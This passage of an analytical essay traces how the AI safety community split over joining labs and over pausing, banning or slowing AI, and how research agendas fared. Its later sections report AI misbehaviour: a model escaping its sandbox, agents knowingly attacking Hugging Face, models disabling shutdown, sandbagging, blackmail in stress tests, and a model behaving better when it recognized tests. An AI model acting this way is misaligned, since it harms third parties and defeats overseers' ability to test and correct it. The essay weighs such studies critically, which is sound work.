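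These beliefs explain some of the division. MIRI's leaders, who thought today's methods would probably fail, mostly argued from outside the companies, while many people who worked on interpretability or human feedback took jobs there. But there were plenty of exceptions. Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic, and Christiano, one of the leading optimists about existing methods, left OpenAI to work outside the companies. Jacob Coxon had done the same kind of technical work at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

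The two sides did not divide cleanly over morality either. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), admitted that he had no confident answer about what was right if a technology threatened everyone's life but others really would build it anyway. He insisted that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building it has a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He thought Amodei was failing at this, and complained that Amodei had changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone.

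Carlsmith would probably have accepted most of that principle. He wanted Anthropic to support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and thought a time might come when it should leave the race even if no other company did. The two men disagreed more about what people could achieve from inside the company. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has said that if he ran an AI company and could not tell whether its AI was dangerous, his decision to stop would depend largely on whether stopping would persuade governments or rivals to act.

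The split was mainly over strategy. People had to predict how competitors would respond to restraint and whether a company's good intentions would survive success. Technical beliefs settled the matter only for those who thought alignment was nearly hopeless or fairly easy. People also disagreed morally about how much risk one may impose on others because someone else might impose more, but that disagreement alone seldom determined who joined.

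The evidence so far favors the critics on the second prediction. OpenAI's structure did not protect the Superalignment team, and Anthropic weakened its commitments as competition grew. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The first prediction is hard to test because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic.

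### What ties survived?

People who disagreed kept working together and writing to each other. Staff still moved between rival companies. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, left AI safety research at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026, according to the technology news site VKTR. That July, more than 1,300 employees of competing AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Critics also replied to the post in which Carlsmith gave his reasons for leaving Open Philanthropy.

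Trust between the companies declined more. Zarkesh urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other, and objected that Amodei had given only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He argued that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence. His complaint reached readers well beyond the alignment forums, including readers of the Chinese news report *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (IT之家, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic's distrust of its rivals has undermined the race to the top, which depends on their willingness to learn from Anthropic.

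Anthropic's researchers no longer needed Open Philanthropy's grants, but they kept hiring from the old coalition and answering its objections. We would expect this if a shared concern, and not only a shared funder, had held the groups together. Funding could still explain these ties, however, because money had begun to flow from the company's shareholders to the groups that criticized it.

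## Why did they divide over slowing AI development?

In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), the sociologist Robert Benford studied disputes among people who all feared nuclear war. He did fieldwork among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s, and also used interviews and the groups' documents. Some disputes were diagnostic, about the cause of the danger, and others were prognostic, about the remedy. Activists also argued about what Benford called frame resonance, or how to present their case to win the most support.

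Benford found that such disputes could take up a group's time and lose it members, but could also strengthen loyalty within the group and lead to a useful division of labour. A dispute over slowing AI development therefore did not necessarily mean that the alignment coalition was breaking up.

The coalition's main dispute was prognostic, meaning that members disagreed about what should be done. Some wanted a ban, which would forbid certain AI development until people could show that it was safe, however long that took. Others wanted a conditional pause, in which developers would stop now and resume after a fixed time or once some condition was met. AI companies eventually proposed a coordinated slowdown, in which they would keep improving their models, but more slowly. This disagreement stemmed from a diagnostic dispute about whether the danger came from building superintelligence at all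 or from building it carelessly. The coalition also had a resonance dispute about whether to take its case to the general public.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and developers and outside experts to use the time to write common safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Bengio and Musk.

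Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should end large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Nora Belrose argued against a pause in September 2023. She said it would deprive alignment researchers of better models to learn from, and that progress might be more sudden when it resumed because chips would have kept improving.

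In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still thought that slowing AI development had made little sense in 2023. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of that year could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying their alignment to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria".

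This objection is reasonable against a pause meant for laboratory work, but less convincing against the letter, whose signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and ways of tracking large computing systems. People could have started that work regardless of which models were available. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies complained in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. Three years of preparation would have been useful by then, though a six-month pause might not have led to it.

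### From a pause to a ban

Some people wanted to turn the letter into a campaign. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its members protest and lobby politicians for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Under those conditions, the pause could last as long as a ban.

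Many people in alignment had little experience of this kind of politics. In the forum post *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) complained that for ten years the field had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. Its members had considered it gauche to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal. When the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation, they had no plan for using that support.

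In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication now took priority over its technical research, and later that year it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explained this position in *The Problem*. They thought companies might build AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they expected it to cause human extinction if it was built with anything like current methods. If they are right, better safety practices at the companies would not help much, and only a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent a catastrophe.

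Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They wanted a treaty that would put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also wanted to outlaw publishing research that made AI training more efficient, because otherwise people could eventually build superintelligence without exceeding the limit.

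The philosopher William MacAskill thought this proposal was very unlikely to succeed and might do harm. He argued that if the leading developers stopped and then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, their rivals would have caught up, leaving more companies in the race. He also thought the proposal distracted from more practical measures. His argument depends on the ban failing partway, which MIRI would agree is dangerous, but he and MIRI disagreed about whether a partial measure could be enough.

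The Future of Life Institute found wording that more people could accept. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Soares signed, as did Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, but Altman and Amodei did not.

The proposed prohibition was a much more definite remedy than anything in the extinction statement two years earlier, and the company heads who had signed that statement did not sign this one. But the signatories did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would recognize superintelligence before building it, or how much agreement among scientists would be enough. Someone who expected the science to take five years could therefore sign alongside someone who hoped nobody would ever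 try to build superintelligence.

### The companies propose a slowdown

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, because AI companies were close to automating their own research and competition made it hard for any one of them to hold back. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, by then at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

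Events in the next two months made the request more urgent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Pachocki then argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human staff worked. By 11 September, Altman had told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

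In his first essay on the subject, published at about the same time, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

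Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The limits on progress would need government help, partly because rivals who agree to restrict what they develop may break competition law. Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver for such agreements.

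Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Agreeing on the details was harder. Altman later took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

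In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would give the government power to block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, and had also delayed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

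### What "slower" meant

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. But he and his colleagues thought developers should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international slowdown. They thought this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Development should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

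The group estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay the automation of AI research. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout takeoff. The six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thought this estimate was slightly too low.

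Amodei had described the same six weeks as "very substantial" in a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted for discussion. He compared the six weeks with the lead that one American company usually has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. Both judgements can be right, because six weeks is a large commercial sacrifice but delays danger very little if the company's other research continues. People who judged a slowdown by what it cost the company were therefore likely to think better of Anthropic than people who judged it by how long it delayed danger.

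The same passage put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment. American companies that slowed down by that much on their own would use up their whole lead, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. He proposed seeking both, using tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead. Lifland and his colleagues thought many years would be necessary, more than export controls are likely to provide. Much of their disagreement with Amodei about international negotiation thus comes from different estimates of how long alignment will take.

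The main proposals differed in who would act and when the restriction would end:

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Who would act | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work towards superintelligence | Governments, by treaty | No set date |
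| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Lifland | AI research and development | American developers first, then other countries | When people are confident of safety, or if talks with China fail |
| Amodei | The rate of improvement, without a halt | Companies, then governments | No set date |

### Should one company stop first?

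A company can also stop without waiting for the others. In late 2026 Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay opposing a strategy he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which means leaving or halting dangerous work at once and explaining why to the press and governments. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and failing that a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If neither was possible, he did not want the careful companies to drop out and leave the race to the others.

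In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thought the practical differences were smaller than they looked, since Alexander still supported campaigning for a global pause.

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had picked the weakest version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than writing one definition for the whole industry. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a month, and the rival gains a month on it, it resumes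 with a two-month lead.

Irving argued that a company willing to stop unilaterally would not necessarily be even more willing to promise to pause if others did. To keep such a promise, it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused, and companies rarely act on evidence of that kind. A company that has already stopped gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

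Altman's quick response to Amodei is some evidence that rivals will copy a public commitment. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than halting research, and OpenAI had already been considering a slowdown. Nobody has tested whether other companies would follow one that stopped work on capabilities altogether. I think Irving's version is therefore worth trying, since the sacrifice is limited and the result would settle more than further argument about game theory.

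### Should the campaign involve the public?

The groups also disagreed about whom to persuade. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in 2025 against building a popular AI safety movement. He thought opponents would portray it as a front for wealthy donors and that its founders would not be able to control it. He expected supporters with other complaints about AI to outnumber those worried about catastrophe and replace their carefully designed policies with cruder ones. Experts who had spent years winning officials' trust might then lose it through their association with the movement.

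Wiblin (2026) made the opposite case in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours. The article cited polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, though few of these people considered the issue extremely important. Wiblin argued that politicians would act if voters cared more, because they greatly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. Stopping the race would also be feasible, in Wiblin's view, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines.

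Some campaigners wanted to join forces with people who worry about their jobs, their children or a data centre near their home, because these people already care a great deal. A photograph in Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, shows what such an alliance might look like: a march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. The marchers objected to new data centres and to AI's effects on society and the environment, and called for a pause until laws provided safety measures and democratic controls.

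Groups that unite to slow AI development for different reasons may want different things once they have some power. A town that keeps out a data centre has achieved its aim even if the company builds it elsewhere, but someone worried about extinction has gained almost nothing. Rules can protect children from chatbots without affecting the automation of AI research. Such an alliance works best when all its members demand less AI development overall.

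Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, disagreed with the caution she kept hearing from colleagues. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, posted on 10 November 2026, she argued that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Badly designed rules will often slow AI by accident, a harm she considered small, like that of overregulation. This is a good answer to Leicht's worry about crude policies if the rules slow everybody, but a rule that held back only the more careful companies could make things worse.

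Grace also thought a halt to AI development was unlikely to last extremely long, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. The history of nuclear power counts somewhat against this, since American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Still, a delay of a few decades is a small loss compared with extinction, though a larger one for people who are ill now and might have been cured. She also doubted that involving the public was very dangerous, whereas her colleagues seemed to see the public as a powerful, unpredictable force that was best left alone.

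### Radical flanks

The guilt by association that Leicht fears is what sociologists call a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme members discredit the rest. The effect can also be positive. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights organizations grew as Black radicals became more prominent, probably because donors preferred to deal with the moderates.

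In two experiments in 2022, using descriptions of animal rights and climate groups, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as property destruction. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. MIRI has a radical agenda but conventional tactics, so the experiments give little reason to expect its demand for a ban to make Amodei's slowdown look moderate. The demand might still do so in negotiations with companies or officials, which the experiments did not cover.

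Chenoweth and Schock's 2015 study of mass nonviolent campaigns found that armed groups on the same side tended to reduce participation and did not generally improve a campaign's chances. After someone attacked Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI and other groups that campaign against AI development condemned the attack. They had a practical reason as well as a moral one, because they depended on persuading ordinary people to join them.

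### Reunion or lasting split?

By the end of 2026 the coalition agreed on more policies than it had in 2023. Anthropic and some of its sharpest critics supported mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further in regulating frontier AI, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Members who disagreed about a ban could work together for these measures, which is the useful division of labour that Benford thought a dispute might produce.

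Their distrust had grown at the same time. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. The joint statement accusing Anthropic of recklessness came less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the Bay Area's AI thinkers had moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He had admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and was dismayed to find him defending a fallback in which the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before anyone else catches up. He thought this was, in practice, the same as open nationalists' plan for winning the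 race.

Buterin's criticism is somewhat unfair to Alexander, who would much rather have a pause. But Buterin points out that a slowdown does not settle the disagreement over whether anyone should be trusted to go first. People within the companies are also divided. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wants the company to support a halt for everyone, which is more than its chief executive has offered.

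The groups would still have reason to disagree about a binding halt that covered every developer, including those in China. Alexander, Lifland and MIRI's leaders would all welcome one. It would address Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but not his other reasons for rejecting a pause, which were that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely.

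## How did the coalition affect which research was done?

Alignment research began mostly as philosophy and mathematics, but most of it now consists of experiments on existing AI models. In the genealogy dataset, which also supplied the earlier grant totals, "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This category includes agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad philosophical work on global risks. Technical safety work, such as interpretability and evaluations, rose to about 60%.

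The percentages exaggerate the decline in theory. Its share fell from 67% to 6%, but the count only fell from 6 of 9 events in the first period to about 5 of roughly 82 in the last. Many of the early events are also foundings of organizations, each of which counts the same as a single paper. Since the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, the dataset is better evidence that other kinds of work grew enormously than that theory shrank.

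Staff counts show the imbalance more directly. A September 2025 tally of technical AI safety organizations found about 620 staff, of whom 8 worked at groups devoted to agent foundations and about 122 at groups classed under interpretability. The interpretability figure is too high because it includes all 40 people the tally counted at Anthropic. The tally also misses many university researchers. Even without Anthropic, interpretability had about ten times as many people as agent foundations.

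Researchers still work on the problems that MIRI and Russell's group argued about, though much of the original work on them has ended. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists 24 agendas that might help with specifying human values and 6 that might help make an AI accept correction. Its section on evaluations lists 34 papers on measuring models' capabilities, 13 on how well models act autonomously and 11 on whether they understand their own situation. The survey is based on only about two hours of work per entry, and an agenda may have one supporter or fifty, so these numbers roughly show the range of work, but not how much effort goes into each part.

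### Two agendas with opposite fates

Agent foundations shrank despite Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. In the genealogy dataset, the agenda received more money than its number of papers would predict. Jobs are a better guide to the agenda's size than papers, because its researchers published largely on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and its name hardly appears on the preprint server before 2024. The 2025 tally lists MIRI as having left the field in 2024, which leaves three small groups. Logical induction impressed one influential reviewer, but the agenda produced little that people working on neural networks could use.

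Learning from human feedback needed hardly any dedicated grants. The dataset lists none under that heading, although Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have helped. AI companies employed many of the researchers and later used the results in their products. Papers on the method rose 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while AI safety papers of all kinds, counted in a separate search of the dataset, rose 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. The search terms for human feedback also cover later techniques, such as training a model on people's choices without first building a network to predict them, so not all of the growth came from work on Christiano's original method.

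An agenda may prosper or fade because of its merits, because of how well it suits language models, or because of who funds it and who knows whom. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Agent foundations | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Its own researchers give up on it while they still have money | It solves the problem its inventors designed it for |
| Fit with language models | Other agendas that don't study language models fade at the same time | It spreads when chatbots do, including among people who don't fear a catastrophe |
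| The coalition's structure | Work stops when a funder loses interest, whatever the results | It stays mostly among people with the same funders and friends |

MIRI's leaders became pessimistic about their research in 2020, while Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant was still running, so a loss of funding does not explain why agent foundations declined. Their pessimism is some evidence that the work was not succeeding by its own standards, but theorists who expect powerful AI soon may also stop because they think they have run out of time. Value learning had also faded from the dataset's list of events by 2021, which suggests that the rise of large neural networks hurt both agendas. The coalition's structure better explains why agent foundations lasted as long as it did, since a donor with similar values kept funding it after unfavourable reviews.

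A move by AI companies to systems with explicit goals and plans would help show why agent foundations was unpopular. If the main reason was that it had little to do with language models, interest should revive. If interest didn't revive, critics would have a stronger case that the theory was unproductive.

Research on human feedback also grew mostly because the method suited language models. The number of papers rose from 43 to 275 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and the method spread far beyond the coalition. It is good at making chatbots do what users ask, but Christiano also wanted methods that would still work on systems too capable for people to judge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which training harder against a learned reward at first improved a model's performance and then made it worse by a more accurate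 measure. A method can therefore succeed commercially without solving the safety problem that motivated it, and a count of papers cannot distinguish the two kinds of success.

### Who made mechanistic interpretability popular?

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders. The dataset's search found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The total number of AI safety papers grew slightly faster, so interpretability probably did not crowd out other published research, even if it took a large share of attention and new recruits.

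In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that mechanistic interpretability had received far more attention than it deserved. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) said support for the field should depend on its track record and not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

He was right that Anthropic's leaders had promoted interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published a month earlier, Amodei recalled that the founders had made it central to the company. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it, and wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model.

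The charge against grantmakers is weaker, because very little of the grant money in the dataset went specifically to interpretability, though general fellowships such as MATS also trained people for it. The work also attracted researchers for other reasons. Amodei pointed out that they could do much of it without huge computing resources. Transformer quotes a less flattering account from 2024 by two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who said that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza."

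Enthusiasm from a company's leaders doesn't show that the research was bad, because they may have promoted it for good scientific reasons. Hendrycks therefore also had to show that the results were poor. He argued that nobody could compress a model whose parameters fill terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. His examples of disappointing results included:

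- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. A 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. In a 2021 study, it responded to quite different sentences when researchers used another dataset.
- A DeepMind analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023. It took months to find the components involved in one task, and they explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

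The last two are good evidence against claims to have found the single function of a neuron or group of neurons. Saliency maps are less relevant, since they do not try to reconstruct a network's internal steps. Hendrycks was also arguing for representation engineering, a rival method used by his own group that studies and alters patterns across many neurons at once.

Potts, at Stanford, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists had not given up on, because people had built the networks themselves. He also listed discoveries about networks' internal workings that had led to better models, but admitted that he still had no success story about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour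 and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a discovery about its internal mechanism.

Potts consoled his colleagues with a list of fields that people had once considered useless, including number theory and neural networks. The list is weak evidence because it omits dismissed fields that never proved useful. More practically, he advised diversifying away from AI safety. If interpretability researchers did this, their field would depend less on the coalition, but less of its work might serve the coalition's original purpose in supporting it.

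### Google DeepMind's change of course

Later in 2025 some of the field's leading researchers accepted part of the criticism. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal activity into concepts that people can recognize. The team cut back this work in March 2025. In December, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how networks work and would instead choose a concrete safety problem and use the simplest method that solved it.

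Nanda and colleagues had measured their progress on sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately a small set of concepts could reproduce the network's activity. Better scores taught them little about whether the tool was useful. When they tested it on practical tasks, detectors built from these concepts mostly failed to work better in unfamiliar conditions, contrary to their prediction. The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. They concluded that it was useful, but not enough to justify the field's level of investment.

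Their favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could tell they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Potts had been unable to point to a success like this a few months earlier. In 2026 Anthropic also audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The tool's output indicated that the model recognized 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts as tests, but under 1% of transcripts from real use. Hendrycks's claim that interpretability had roughly non-existent returns is therefore out of date. But subtracting a broad pattern of activity is closer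 to the approach he recommended than to explaining a network neuron by neuron, so his preference for working at a higher level seems better supported than his verdict on the whole field.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, still defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared full understanding to fixing a faulty program with a proper debugger instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of knowing when it will fail on a new kind of AI. As evidence of progress, he noted that researchers in 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, while his team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team had done this in small models specially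 trained to be easy to understand, and he acknowledged that every existing technique still scored zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has found something important but also missed something. The two camps disagreed less about funding than the titles of their work suggest. Nanda and colleagues did not want ambitious work to stop. One critic thought Gao's goal was probably impossible but still wanted most of the research to continue, because it might produce new tools and apply to very different AI systems.

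A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, evidently Hendrycks, blamed the field's earlier enthusiasm on a "genius worship culture" around Olah and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Admiration for Olah may well have attracted people to the work. But DeepMind's team, a leading one, publicly changed direction after about a year of discouraging results, which is quick by scientific standards. It credited critics inside and outside the safety community with helping to change its mind. If loyalty had protected the agenda from evidence, the team would probably have changed direction more slowly or more quietly.

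### Did shared concern bias the reading of results?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that people who fear AI will deceive its makers may be too ready to see deception in an experiment. They were criticising research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The critics worked within the field, at the UK AI Security Institute, and they took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence about it.

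They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers raised her almost as their own child. Researchers tended to write down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded all his trainers' exchanges with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

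Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming was open to the same mistakes. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers, and they belonged to a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had yet been through formal peer review.

Their specific examples are more persuasive than the analogy. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to exclude bots, and pretended to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another study, a model told to finish a set of maths problems also received an order to shut down, and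 it sometimes disabled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested that a model might waver in the same way over something harmless, such as being told to recommend one dessert and then being told that another was better.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He thought control conditions were essential for measuring how often a model misbehaves, somewhat less important for showing that it is capable of sophisticated deception, and least important for stress tests, which look for any failure at all. Anthropic's study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee was a stress test, he wrote, and the paper said so prominently. He rejected the complaint about describing models as if they had beliefs and intentions. Even if a model is only playing a character, he argued, the character's goals matter because users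 deal with the character.

The distinction is a good one, since a single counterexample refutes a claim that a model always behaves well, but it doesn't address how other people use the results. A stress test that finds one case of blackmail is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it, and readers who already expect AI to scheme are likely to remember the blackmail but not how the test was set up.

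Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how earlier scientists refused to explain animals' behaviour by beliefs or intentions, for fear of treating animals as human, and how later work found complex thought in crows, octopuses and even bees. The neurobiologist Gilestro calls a related error the "mimicry trap", in which people admit that an animal or a machine has done something clever but dismiss it as imitation. These cases show that a demand for simple explanations can bias researchers too, but not that the scheming studies were right.

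Later evidence supports each side on different points. Nanda and colleagues investigated the shutdown behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its written reasoning, and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied. People who worry about misaligned AI found this result, which is close to what the dessert example would lead one to expect.

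The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the opposite conclusion. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to claims that models "know" when someone is testing them, because the studies showed only that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. When Anthropic's team changed the model's internal activity, its behaviour on the tests also changed. Unless the intervention disrupted the model in some unrelated way, its recognition of tests had been affecting its behaviour.

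The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious because nobody had written a story to provoke it. A METR investigation quoted by Großmann found that agents recognized the attack as unintended and took part anyway. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This shows that harmful and knowingly unauthorized behaviour can happen outside contrived role-play, which was reasonable to doubt in 2025, though it doesn't prove that the agents had lasting secret goals.

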